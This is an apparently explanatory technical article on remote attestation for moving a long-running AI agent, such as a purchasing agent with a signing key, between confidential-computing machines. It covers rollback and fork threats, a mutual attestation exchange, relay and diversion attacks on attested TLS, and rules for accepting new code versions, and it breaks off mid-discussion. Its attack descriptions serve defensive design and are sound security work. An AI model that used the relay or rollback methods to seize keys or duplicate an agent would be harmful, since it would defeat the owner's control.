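# Remote attestation of successor AI agents: verifying approved code and authentic inherited state

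## What must be proved when an AI agent moves to a new machine?

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party signed evidence of the software it runs and the hardware it runs on. People mainly use it to help decide whether to send secrets to a machine they cannot inspect.

An AI agent is a language model together with the program, instructions, tools, stored memory and credentials through which it acts over time. An agent that works for months will outlast individual machines, and each time its owner restarts, upgrades or moves it, a new instance (the successor) takes over from the old one (the predecessor). The hand-over is the procedure that passes state, keys and the right to act between them. When someone other than the owner runs the machines, the predecessor must check what it is handing its secrets to, and the successor must check that the memory it receives is authentic.

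Most of the tested techniques for such checks were developed for ordinary programs and virtual machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys protected hardware for AI agents and finds several building blocks mature enough for targeted use, but no established framework that combines them.

Suppose a purchasing agent buys parts for a company. It holds a private signing key, and suppliers accept any order signed with that key. It has accumulated 1,048,576 (2²⁰) memory records of price offers, staff approvals, delivery notes and payments. The agent runs on machine A and must move to machine B. The same cloud operator runs both machines, and the company does not trust that operator with the key or the records.

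### What the agent consists of, and what a restart loses

| Part | In the purchasing agent | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls | Reloads from disk |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | Reload from disk, or stay with a model provider |
| Instructions | Spending limits, rules for choosing suppliers | Reload from configuration files |
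| Tools | Links to ordering systems and a bank | Definitions reload; open connections are gone |
| Memory | 1,048,576 records, plus the text the model is working from | Stored records survive; working text survives only if a log holds it |
| Credentials | The signing key | Survives only in protected storage or with a separate key service |
| Unfinished work | An order sent, with no confirmation yet | Lost, unless the agent wrote it down in time |

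These parts change at different speeds. An agent's choice of model, tools and prompt can change while its program stays the same, as Mihalcea (2026) notes in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

Restoring an agent's files does not restore anything held only in working memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down and rebuilds agents' sandboxes, the isolated environments in which they run code. This is safe only if no later step depends on a background service, an open network connection, an interactive shell session or the live memory of an interpreter. Restoring only the files is a common shortcut. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their files with the version-control tool Git and lose the running process, including its debugging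 history.

Keeping an agent's log outside the container it runs in helps a good deal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company first put every component of its hosted agents into one container, so the whole session was lost if the container failed. Its engineers then moved the log of events outside. A new copy of the controlling program can now read the log and resume from the last event, and code the model writes cannot reach the credentials.

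Even a good log can fail to show whether an interrupted action was completed. Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice and its machine fails before it records the payment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, produced this failure in a workflow built on LangGraph, a framework for writing agents. One approval led to two payments because the latest saved state still showed the invoice as approved and unpaid. They then forced a failure between action and record in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the agent acted before recording, which risks repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, which risks skipping it. Preventing both errors requires help from outside the agent, such as a bank that recognises and ignores repeated requests.

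Wu and colleagues restored randomly chosen saved states across 1,735 benchmark runs on five agent systems. In 67.2% of runs, some internal state that mattered was missing from the saved copy and came back in a different version. The restored agent had lost track of an outside action in only 2.3% of runs, but few of the benchmark tasks acted on outside services, so that figure is a poor guide to agents that make payments. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) notes that the newest saved state may contain work that has already failed a check, in which case it is better to resume from an older one.

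### Four claims

Before the company can rely on the agent on machine B, four things have to be true:

1. The successor runs approved code on genuine protected hardware.
2. Its state came unaltered from the predecessor.
3. That state is the latest.
4. No other instance continues from it.

If the code or the hardware is wrong, the operator can get the key, either by starting a doctored program that copies out every secret it receives or by starting the approved program on an ordinary virtual machine and reading the memory from outside. For this reason, the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, treats checks on the code and the hardware as equally essential. Whoever holds the key can keep signing orders after the hand-over, until the suppliers stop accepting it.

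A successor that works exactly as designed can still do harm if its inherited state has been altered. If the operator changes one bank account number among the 1,048,576 records, the agent pays the wrong party. Deleting the note that a supplier failed an inspection causes the agent to order from that supplier again.

A rollback passes off an old but genuine copy of the agent's state as the latest one. A check for tampering does not detect this, because the predecessor did produce that state. If the copy is a week old, it lacks the past week's payments, and the agent makes them again. In the LangGraph case, by contrast, the software resumed from the newest state it had. So even proof that a saved state is the latest does not show that it reflects everything that has happened.

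The operator can also leave the agent on machine A running after the one on B has started, or start B twice. Either way, the result is a fork, meaning two or more running instances that each continue from the same state. Each copy has the real key, and its records are fully current at the moment of copying. If $40,000 of the month's budget remains, two copies can each spend all of it, and neither has a record of the other's orders. Forking an agent takes no special skill. Wu and colleagues describe how E2B, a service that hosts agents' sandboxes, lets its customers start several sandboxes from one snapshot, running processes included. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that nobody can enforce that an agent instance is unique without some tie to hardware.

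Teechan, a system for exchanging cryptocurrency between protected programs, was secure on a fixed machine. In *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018), Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues showed that a careless method of moving it would let an attacker restart it from an old balance (rollback) or run two copies with inconsistent balances (fork).

For computers in cars and small devices, *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements that overlap heavily with the four claims. It also requires that the state stay secret in transit, that a device refuse to go back to an older version of the program, and that the source keep running if the move fails. Secrecy largely follows from the claim about code and hardware, provided the predecessor encrypts the state so that only a successor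 that has passed that check can read it.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same value. Changing one digit in one of the agent's records changes the hash of the whole collection. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature from a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed exactly this message, but not that the message is the latest one, so signatures alone cannot stop a rollback.

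A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operating system and operator should be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it by three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. The definition requires only "a level of assurance" of each property, and that level varies between products.

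An enclave is a TEE that holds a single program, as in Intel SGX. A confidential virtual machine holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as in Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Forough and colleagues judge confidential virtual machines better suited to a complete agent service, though they require trusting more code.

When a program loads into a TEE, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and initial data. SGX computes it over the contents and properties of each page of the enclave's memory, and the same program gives the same value on any machine. The company can therefore work out its purchasing agent's expected measurement in advance. A reference value is a measurement that a verifier has decided in advance to accept.

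To show the measurement to a remote recipient, the machine produces a quote, which is a signed statement of the TEE's measurement and platform version. The machine signs the quote with a hardware-protected key certified by the processor's manufacturer, so the recipient can trace the signature to the manufacturer. A quote can also carry a few bytes from the program, such as a key for opening an encrypted connection to it.

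### Why sealed state stays behind

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when its application closes or crashes, or when the machine hibernates or shuts down. Any data it needs later must be saved to disk, which the operator controls. On a single machine, the enclave can protect this data by sealing it, which means encrypting it so that only a given program or signer, usually on a given processor, can decrypt it. Alder and colleagues explain that SGX developers can seal data to a program's exact measurement, so that only the identical program can decrypt it, or to their own signing identity, which allows upgrades because any program from the same developer can decrypt the data. In both cases the processor derives the encryption key from a secret unique to that chip.

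The company can copy the purchasing agent's sealed records to machine B and start the identical program there, and the measurement will match. But B's processor derives a different key, so the program can't decrypt the records. Sealing therefore prevents the owner, as well as the operator, from using the records on another machine. SGX's monotonic counters, which a program can increase but never decrease, help it recognise old state, but they are also tied to one machine.

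The successor can get the storage key in two main ways. A third party that the company trusts can hold the key and release it to any workload that passes remote attestation. ANSSI expects this to be the more common arrangement in clouds, because it allows workloads to move. Alternatively, the predecessor, while it is still running, can check the successor and send it the keys directly. In both cases, the third party or the predecessor decides on evidence whether to release the keys, and this decision replaces a rule built into the chip.

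Without such support, Wilde and colleagues say, the only option is to take code, state and keys out of the TEE unencrypted and load them in again, which exposes them to any malware along the way. They also say that no commercial TEE securely supports a program's whole life. They must mean that none offers trusted time, updates and moves together, because Intel TDX does have a migration feature, which Mihalcea gives as a use case for remote attestation.

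### Who checks whom

The IETF's architecture for remote attestation, RATS, supplies standard names for the parties. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334, define three main roles:

- The attester produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, and with the manufacturer's statements about its hardware, and issues a result.
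- The relying party uses the result to decide what to do.

In the purchasing example, the successor on machine B is the attester, and its quote is the evidence. The predecessor on machine A is the relying party because it must decide whether to release the signing key. The verifier could be a server the company owns or code inside the predecessor, since one entity may fill several roles. When the successor checks the predecessor, they swap the roles of attester and relying party.

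An attester's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and then shows the result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Who runs the verifier matters more to the company than which model is used. If the cloud operator runs it, the company can trust a favourable result only as much as it trusts the operator.

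### What the operator can do

The usual threat model assumes that the operator controls everything outside the TEE: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the network and the storage. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* (Reshetova and Bilbao), part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that such a host can attack the confidentiality, integrity or freshness of any data passing between a protected virtual machine and its devices. When the successor reads its records from disk, the operator chooses which copy it receives, even an old one. Encryption can hide the records and expose changes to them, but it cannot show that a newer copy exists.

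The Confidential Computing Consortium calls integrity, rollback and replay attacks a grey area that some vendors cover and others do not. Forough and colleagues find that trusted execution environments (TEEs) do not guarantee resistance to rollback without extra mechanisms. An attestation quote from machine B can support the claim about code and hardware, but proving that the state is the latest and that no second instance exists requires separate mechanisms.

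The operator can also refuse service at any time by denying machine B processor time, blocking the hand-over or switching everything off. Threat models for TEEs exclude such denial of service because no protocol can force an operator to run a program. A good protocol can still ensure that interference only stops the agent, without leaking a key or creating a duplicate.

The sources differ somewhat on physical attacks. The Consortium counts basic ones, such as tapping the memory bus, as in scope and excludes only invasive work on the chip. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. It advises customers not to rely on the technology when the provider may be hostile, and to use a trusted provider or their own guarded hardware instead. The purchasing agent's company is a customer whose provider may be hostile. Anything its agent proves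 on machine B depends on the assumption that the operator has not broken into the chip.

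## How does one enclave check another before it sends anything?

Before the purchasing agent on machine A sends anything to machine B, it must learn which program is running there and whether its encrypted connection ends inside that program. A quote identifies the program. Tying the quote to the connection has proved harder, and in 2026 several vendors published security advisories for products that did it badly. The steps are much the same for enclaves and for confidential virtual machines.

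### Local and remote attestation

Two enclaves on one machine can check each other without a digital signature, through local attestation. In Intel SGX, enclave X requests a report from the processor, addressed to enclave Y. The processor writes X's measurement into the report and adds an authentication code, using a key derived from a secret in the chip and Y's measurement. Y gets the same key from the processor and recomputes the code. If the codes match, this shows that a program with X's measurement is running on the same chip.

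No other chip can derive that key, so machine B cannot verify the report. Remote attestation replaces the authentication code with a signature that anyone can check. *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation* (Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg) describes how manufacturers do this. On SGX, an Intel program called the Quoting Enclave checks the local report and signs its contents with a key specific to the device. Intel TDX works similarly. On AMD's processors, a separate security processor signs the evidence about a virtual machine directly. Arm's CCA builds its evidence in layers: the hardware attests to a monitor, the monitor attests to the software that manages protected virtual machines, and that software attests to the virtual machine itself.

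### The exchange between machine A and machine B

Each enclave has to check the other. Suppose the predecessor does its own verifying, and its code contains the manufacturer's root certificate and a list of reference values. The two enclaves agree on a key by Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each picks a secret number, sends a public value computed from it, and combines the other's public value with its own secret. Both get the same result, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. Below, *g* is a public base and H is a hash function.

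1. The predecessor picks a nonce *m* (a random number that it will use only once) and a secret *x*. It sends *m* and X = gˣ to machine B.
2. The successor picks its own nonce *n* and secret *y*, and computes Y = gʸ.
3. The successor computes *s* = H("successor", *m*, *n*, X, Y) and asks its platform for a quote with *s* in the report-data field, which holds 64 bytes of the program's choosing.
4. The platform signs the quote, which also covers the successor's measurement, the firmware version and a debug flag. The successor sends *n*, Y and the quote to machine A.
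5. The predecessor makes six checks and stops if any of them fails:
   - A chain of certificates leads from the quote's signature to the manufacturer's root certificate.
   - None of those certificates is on the manufacturer's revocation lists.
   - The firmware is at least as new as the predecessor's policy demands.
   - The debug flag is off, because the host can read the memory of a TEE in debug mode.
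   - The measurement equals a reference value. (Choosing those values is a separate problem.)
   - The report data equals the hash *s*, which the predecessor recomputes for itself.
6. The predecessor computes *p* = H("predecessor", *m*, *n*, X, Y) and obtains a quote containing *p*. It also signs *p* with the agent's signing key and sends both to machine B. The successor makes the same six checks, with *p* in place of *s*, and verifies the signature.
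7. Each side computes gˣʸ and derives a session key from it and from all the messages so far. They exchange short authentication codes under that key to confirm that both have it, and then erase *x* and *y*.
8. The predecessor encrypts the agent's signing key and records under the session key and sends them.

The nonces stop the operator from replaying an old quote, such as one made before somebody found a flaw in the firmware. The words "successor" and "predecessor" stop a quote made for one role from being used for the other, which matters when both sides run the same program and so have the same measurement.

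The operator controls machine A's network and clock, so it can undermine the check against revocation lists by continuing to give the predecessor last month's list. The company can prevent this by running the verifier on its own server, which fetches the lists and signs its result together with the nonce *m*.

The successor needs the signature in step 6 because a measurement identifies a program, not one running copy of it. Niemi and colleagues point out that many processes can share the same code, while a private key can single out one of them. Without the signature, the operator could start a new copy of the approved old version, feed it invented records and have it pass them to the successor. That copy's quote would pass all six checks. The company therefore puts the agent's public key into the successor's initial data before the move.

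### Chains through helper enclaves

Every program that might move would need to repeat a lot of delicate code. Each machine can instead run one helper enclave that handles transfers for all the others, as in the migration design by Alder and colleagues. The predecessor and the helper on machine A check each other by local attestation. The two helpers then run the remote exchange, and the helper on machine B checks the successor by local attestation. Mihalcea describes the same arrangement for moving confidential workloads between platforms, using Intel TDX's migration service machines as the example.

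In such a chain, the predecessor never receives a quote from its successor. It sends the helper on machine A a list of the measurements it will accept, and that helper forwards the list to the helper on machine B, which compares it with the successor's local report. The predecessor must therefore also have reference values for the helpers, and a bug in a helper exposes every agent that moves through it. Each link also needs its own keys and its own hash in the report data, or an attacker can insert itself between an agent and its helper.

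### How an impostor can use a genuine quote

Suppose the report data in step 3 held only the predecessor's nonce *m*. On machine B, the operator starts the approved successor in a real TEE and an impostor program in an ordinary virtual machine. The impostor receives the predecessor's first message, forwards *m* to the real successor and gets back a valid quote containing that nonce. It sends this quote to machine A with its own public value Z in place of Y. The signature, firmware, debug flag and measurement all pass the predecessor's checks, so the predecessor agrees on a key with the impostor and sends it the company's signing key.

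This is a relay attack. The hash in step 3 prevents it, because the genuine successor's quote covers Y and the impostor cannot get a quote that covers Z. The impostor can still forward Y unchanged, but it doesn't know *y*, so it cannot compute the session key.

A diversion attack sends the connection to the wrong machine. The IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has obtained the attestation key of a single machine anywhere in the world. The attacker redirects a connection meant for a particular cloud provider to the compromised machine and can then forge quotes containing any measurement.

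*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on an earlier draft standard. Both protocols replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence, so a client checks what the server is running but not whose server it is. Mihalcea's draft therefore recommends that protocol designers use attestation alongside ordinary authentication and bind the evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider gives each machine. Working-group participants have asked how a client would learn which identifiers are legitimate.

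*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a trustworthy organisation vouch for its own machines, and assumes that nobody can physically attack them on its premises. This only partly solves the purchasing company's problem, because the operator it distrusts would be doing the vouching. It would still keep outsiders from diverting the agent to a machine elsewhere.

### Attested TLS

Most developers would rather add attestation to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, than write the eight steps themselves. In TLS 1.3, the client opens with a nonce and a Diffie-Hellman value. The server replies with its own, and both sides derive keys that encrypt the rest of this opening exchange (the handshake). The server then uses those keys to send an encrypted certificate and a signature over the messages so far. Both sides then derive further keys for application data. The certificate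 ties the server's key to a name, but a compromised server can still present a valid certificate.

Designers disagree about when the platform should sign the quote.

| When the platform signs | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake, as in RA-TLS | A server can reuse one quote for many connections | The quote may be old, and a TEE has no trustworthy clock to tell its age by |
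| During the handshake, as in Edgeless Systems' Contrast | The application needs no extra messages for attestation | Relay attacks; slow handshakes; no later changes covered |
| After the handshake, as in systems from Google, Microsoft and SCONE | The quote can cover the secrets of the finished session, and the client can ask for another one later | Something must hold back all data until the quote has passed |

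Supporters of attestation during the handshake also say that it saves a network round trip. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, reports preliminary measurements by Markus Rudy on Contrast. Opening the connection and obtaining evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds (ms) on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 ms on Intel TDX. Verifying the TDX evidence took another 340 ms, while a basic network connection to a neighbouring machine took under 2 ms. Yaroslav Rosomakho, a co-chair of the IETF's working group on attested TLS, objected that the saving depends on distance and may matter between continents. The saving hardly matters for a hand-over, because two TDX machines attesting to each other in turn would need roughly 2.7 seconds and the move happens at most once every few weeks.

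Security is a better reason to choose. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of seven ways to bind evidence to a connection during the handshake. The quote can cover the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the early exporter, the server's public signing key, or one of three combinations of these. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks while normally treating the cryptography as unbreakable. All seven were open to relay attacks.

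The attack is hard to carry out against the versions that cover the server's key. According to OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 33697* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the product Cocos AI, the attacker must first extract the temporary private key that the server uses in the handshake. The attacker then opens its own session with the genuine server, passes on the client's nonce, and collects the evidence. It shows this evidence to the client and signs the client's handshake with the stolen key. The client sees the right nonce and the right public key, but shares its session key with the attacker. The entry listed no known exploitation in March 2026.

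This probably adds little against an attacker who can read a TEE's temporary key, since that attacker could probably read the agent's signing key too. *TEE Anchor* counts designs that bind the server's certificate as robust, and only those that bind nothing but a nonce as weak. Sardar and colleagues answer that a key can leak without anyone reading the TEE's memory. Software inside the virtual machine generates the TLS key from random numbers, and the source of those numbers can fail. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. Sardar and colleagues also mention cloned or rolled-back generator state. A snapshot of a running agent includes its random-number generator, so two copies started from the same snapshot may pick the same "secret" keys. A successor restored from a snapshot must therefore draw fresh randomness before it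 picks *n* and *y*.

Some real products had much simpler flaws. One version of Cocos AI's verifier could accept AMD evidence whose report data was empty or missing, which amounts to skipping the last check in step 5. That flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the relay attack. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the relay findings, and the company Privasys moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. In the same month, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

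They also argue that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, because well-known hardware attacks received lower severity scores. The comparison is shaky because two of the hardware attacks on their list, TEE.fail and wiretap.fail, have no score, and manufacturers leave physical attacks out of their security targets.

Attestation after the handshake prevents the relay attack in a different way. Once a TLS session is established, both ends can derive an extra value, called exported keying material, from the session's secrets. The successor puts a hash of this value into its report data. An attacker in the middle has one session with the predecessor and another with the successor. These sessions have different values, so a quote made for one fails verification in the other, even if the attacker has stolen the successor's TLS signing key.

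Binding a quote made during the handshake to the key that protects the agent's data can be circular. In slides on binding levels, Sardar (2026) distinguishes the Diffie-Hellman secret, the key that protects the handshake and the key that protects application data. Only the last would encrypt the agent's signing key on its way to machine B. TLS derives that key from a record of the handshake that includes the server's certificate message. If the quote travels in that message, it cannot also contain a value that depends on the message. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation during the handshake alone may never achieve binding to the application data key.

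Attesting after the handshake is risky because an encrypted session exists before anyone has checked the quote, and a badly written application could start using it. Sardar's draft forbids the client to send anything secret until the evidence has passed, and Rosomakho proposed a separate layer to enforce such a rule. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes such a layer, a gate called TLSLatch. It lets the client's first message through and then holds back everything else the client sends, including the message that completes the handshake. Meanwhile, the server produces evidence about its Diffie-Hellman value, much as in step 3. The gate releases the held data if the evidence passes and discards them if it fails. It does not change the TLS messages.

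The ProVerif models cover only server authentication, but in a hand-over the predecessor and successor must check each other. A model can also miss a flaw by leaving out the part of the system where it occurs. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA and Intel TDX* included the platform's setup phase and found that integrity, freshness and secrecy failed for the set of components that Intel says must be trusted. Earlier work missed this because it modelled only the attestation protocol.

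Under any protocol, a quote describes the successor only as it was when the quote was signed. The successor could change during the transfer of 1,048,576 records, so the predecessor can send the records first and request a second quote just before sending the signing key. Mihalcea warns that repeating the check can shorten, but not eliminate, the period in which a change could go unnoticed.

### The IETF's working group

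The IETF has set up a working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, to standardise attested TLS. Its charter calls for a protocol in which one or both sides attest and the attestation is bound to the TLS 1.3 connection. The charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to how TLS derives its keys. Sardar argues that attestation during the handshake cannot be made secure for confidential computing without such changes.

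In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026), Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues nevertheless propose attestation during the handshake. In *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*, Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues explain how they brought their proposal within the charter. The evidence now travels in an extension of the certificate message, and the value that binds it no longer depends on TLS's key derivation. Sardar and colleagues reply that this value contains no shared secret and so cannot stop a relay. Another participant, Ritz, has been analysing it independently.

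*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) is the rival proposal. It uses an existing TLS add-on to put the evidence into further certificates, which either side can present after the handshake. Sardar is both the leading critic of the handshake proposal and the lead author of this one, which is a reason to read the criticism with some care. However, four of the handshake proposal's five authors also co-wrote the rival one. The rival proposal's own formal analysis still needed work in March 2026, according to slides by Usama and Tiru (2026).

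Progress has been slow. At the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, 7 participants said they had read the latest version of the handshake proposal and 19 said they had not. In late September, the IETF listed only one document as adopted by the group, the use cases that Mihalcea edits, and listed both protocols as related. A company that wants to move an agent today has to pick a vendor's own protocol.

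### Separate evidence for hardware, runtime and agent

A Huawei team has built a protocol for moving a program between protected environments that closely resembles the exchange above. Pop, Manea and colleagues describe it in *Securely migrating WebAssembly Mobile Agents between secure enclaves*, a poster hosted by Aalto University's security group. They call the program a mobile agent, an old term for software that moves between machines while it runs, and no language model is involved. Their examples include moving a video decoder from a phone to a television.

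The source machine opens a TLS 1.3 connection and asks the target for evidence. The target sends separate evidence about its hardware base and its runtime, the program that will execute the agent. The source checks both. It also stops the agent, measures its code and state, and sends back evidence about its own hardware base, its own runtime and the agent. After checking all of this evidence, the target receives, loads and resumes the agent.

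Huawei's target has no agent yet, so only the source sends evidence about the agent. The target instead proves that it is a suitable empty container. In the purchasing example, by contrast, the successor's program is already running and has its own measurement. Because Huawei's measurement of the agent covers its state as well as its code, the target can also compare what arrives with what the source measured.

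The division would suit AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues complain that today's credentials for running software authenticate "the container and not the content". With separate evidence for the two, a company could accept one runtime for all its agents and identify each agent by its instructions and memory. Nobody has tested Huawei's protocol on a language-model agent, though. It also sends its evidence inside the handshake, so anyone who adopts it should first examine it for relay attacks.

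### Hardware from different manufacturers

Huawei's agents are written in WebAssembly, a portable code format that runs on any processor with a suitable runtime. The team implemented its framework on Intel's virtualisation technology and on three generations of Arm protection. Migration over a local network took between 44.57 milliseconds on powerful Intel processors and 7,041.84 milliseconds on emulated processors with Arm CCA. The slower time is probably due more to the emulation than to the protocol.

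Suppose machine A uses Intel TDX and machine B uses AMD SEV-SNP. The eight steps stay the same because both kinds of quote have a 64-byte field for the hash, but the checks in step 5 differ in almost every detail.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What signs the quote | A Quoting Enclave | The security processor's firmware |
| Signing key | The Quoting Enclave's attestation key | A key derived from chip secrets and the firmware version, or one that AMD issues to the cloud provider |
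| Certificate for that key | Usually comes with the quote | The verifier may have to fetch it separately |
| Median time to connect and obtain evidence, in Rudy's test | 1,020 ms | 140 ms |

The predecessor needs root certificates and revocation lists from both Intel and AMD. It also needs two reference values for the same successor, because the two manufacturers' platforms produce different measurements of identical software. The agent's secrets are only as safe as the weaker platform, because a flaw in either one exposes whatever passes through it.

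The company can run a verifier to do most of this work. The verifier checks each manufacturer's evidence by that manufacturer's rules and issues a signed result in a common format, so the predecessor and successor need only the verifier's public key. However, anyone who takes control of the verifier can approve any machine.

The two sides must also agree on which kinds of evidence they can exchange. Mihalcea's draft calls for a secure way to negotiate this, with a "graceful fallback" for machines that do not support attestation. That may suit an ordinary web service, but a predecessor about to hand over a signing key must refuse to connect to such a machine. Otherwise, the operator could get the key by claiming that machine B does not support attestation.

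## What counts as approved code when the agent contains a model and may be a new version?

The predecessor compares the successor's measurement with a reference value before handing anything over. The simplest rule is that the successor's measurement must equal the predecessor's own. Nobody has to maintain a list of approved measurements, and each side already has the value it needs to check the other. Wilde and colleagues use this rule in Keyfort, their toolkit for small devices, whenever a program moves to another device.

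Requiring equal measurements rules out every change to the program. A security patch changes the program's measurement, so the predecessor refuses the patched version. An agent that runs for months under this rule keeps every flaw found in that time. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues report in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that cloud services often update weekly. The rule would also block the purchasing agent's move from an Intel machine to an AMD one, where even identical software has a different measurement.

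Keyfort therefore has a separate rule for updates, which requires the new program to have the same software identifier and a higher version number. Updates happen on a single device, so changing both the device and the version takes two separate steps.

### Rules that let a patch through

If the company buys the agent's program from a software developer, any rule that accepts new versions gives some power to that developer, or to anyone who steals its signing key.

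| Rule | Does a patch pass? | What a dishonest developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same measurement as the predecessor | No | Nothing new, though a backdoor in the first version stays |
| Any program from one signer | Yes, at once | Sign a program that copies out the agent's keys |
| One signer and a minimum version number | Yes, at once | The same, with a high enough number |
| Signed list of measurements | After the list's signer approves it | Hide a backdoor from the reviewers |
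| Public log and reproducible builds | After it enters the log | Publish a harmful version and hope that nobody inspects it in time |

An SGX quote contains two identities. MRENCLAVE is the program's measurement, and MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key that verifies the developer's signature. A predecessor that checks only MRSIGNER accepts any program that developer has signed, including old releases. Chen and Zhang (2020) warn in *MAGE* that an attacker can exploit an outdated program to compromise others that trust the same signer. Even if the developer is honest, the operator could start a two-year-old release with a known flaw on machine B, let it receive the company's signing key, and use the flaw to read the key.

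A minimum version number prevents this. The structure that an SGX developer signs also holds a product number and a security version number, so the predecessor can demand, say, product 12 at version 7 or later. Keyfort enforces its ban on older versions by keeping each program's latest version number in storage that resists rollback. On hardware without such storage, the protection lasts only until the next restart. The developer chooses the numbers, so if it fixes a flaw and forgets to raise the security version number, the flawed version still passes.

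Version rules are difficult to set when the successor checks the predecessor, because in an upgrade the predecessor always runs the older program. If the successor accepts only the newest version, no upgrade can happen. If it accepts any older version, the operator may have used a known flaw in the predecessor to alter the records before the hand-over. The company must therefore decide which old versions may still hand over their state, separately from which versions may receive it. Banning a badly flawed version prevents every agent still running it from passing on its memory.

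With a signed list, the company or an auditor reviews each release and signs the measurements it accepts. A new program from the developer fails verification until someone else has approved it. The list is only as reliable as the review, and Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues point out that people still find critical flaws in code years after its release. As with revocation lists, the operator can also present an old copy of the list, which may include a version the company has since withdrawn. An expiry date on the list helps only if the predecessor has a trustworthy clock.

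### Public logs and reproducible builds

A reviewer reads source code, but a TEE measures the compiled program. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a byte-for-byte identical program. The reviewer can then compute the measurement and confirm that machine B runs the code they read. Without a reproducible build, a dishonest developer can publish clean source and ship a different program.

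A transparency log is a public record to which entries can be added but never removed. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose one for code that runs in TEEs:

1. The developer signs a claim containing the hash of the new program.
2. The log service checks the claim against its policy, which might require particular compiler checks or a reproducible build. It then adds the claim and returns a signed receipt.
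3. The machine that runs the program presents its quote, the claim and the receipt. The client accepts them only if the hashes match and the signatures are valid.

A receipt can also show that a claim was the newest in its series when the log service issued the receipt. If clients require a receipt issued within the past day, the operator can pass off a superseded version as current for a day at most. Tinfoil (2025), which hosts AI models in protected hardware, describes a simpler check in its own product. Its client software compares the enclave's measurement with an entry in Sigstore, a public log of software signatures, and refuses to connect if they differ.

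A log does not prevent a determined attack. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, that builds a version to spy on one user and presents it as a security update. A client that demands a receipt forces the provider to publicly log this version, where an auditor may find it and can prove who signed it. That should deter a provider with a reputation to lose. It helps the purchasing company less, because the company's signing key could be stolen long before an auditor looks. The company could accept only versions that have been in the log for at least two weeks, but this would also delay urgent patches.

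Someone also has to review everything beneath the agent's program. According to the blog post *Transparency has value*, all cloud providers insert their own virtual firmware into confidential virtual machines, so part of the measured code on machine B comes from the operator that the company distrusts. The post argues that providers must publish the source of this firmware or let customers supply their own. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) compares the layer below this firmware. Intel publishes its TDX modules with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, while AMD's published SEV firmware lacks even basic documentation. Nobody has a scalable way to check that a chip matches its published design.

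### How can two programs each recognise the other?

A reference value is safest inside the program's initial data, because the measurement covers that data and the operator cannot swap the value unnoticed. This causes a problem when two different programs must check each other. Inserting program 2's measurement into program 1 changes program 1's measurement. Inserting that new measurement into program 2 then changes program 2's measurement, so the value stored in program 1 is now wrong.

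Let C₁ and C₂ be the programs' contents, H the hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. The developer needs two measurements that satisfy

m₁ = H(C₁ ‖ m₂) and m₂ = H(C₂ ‖ m₁),

and nobody can feasibly find such a pair for a secure hash function.

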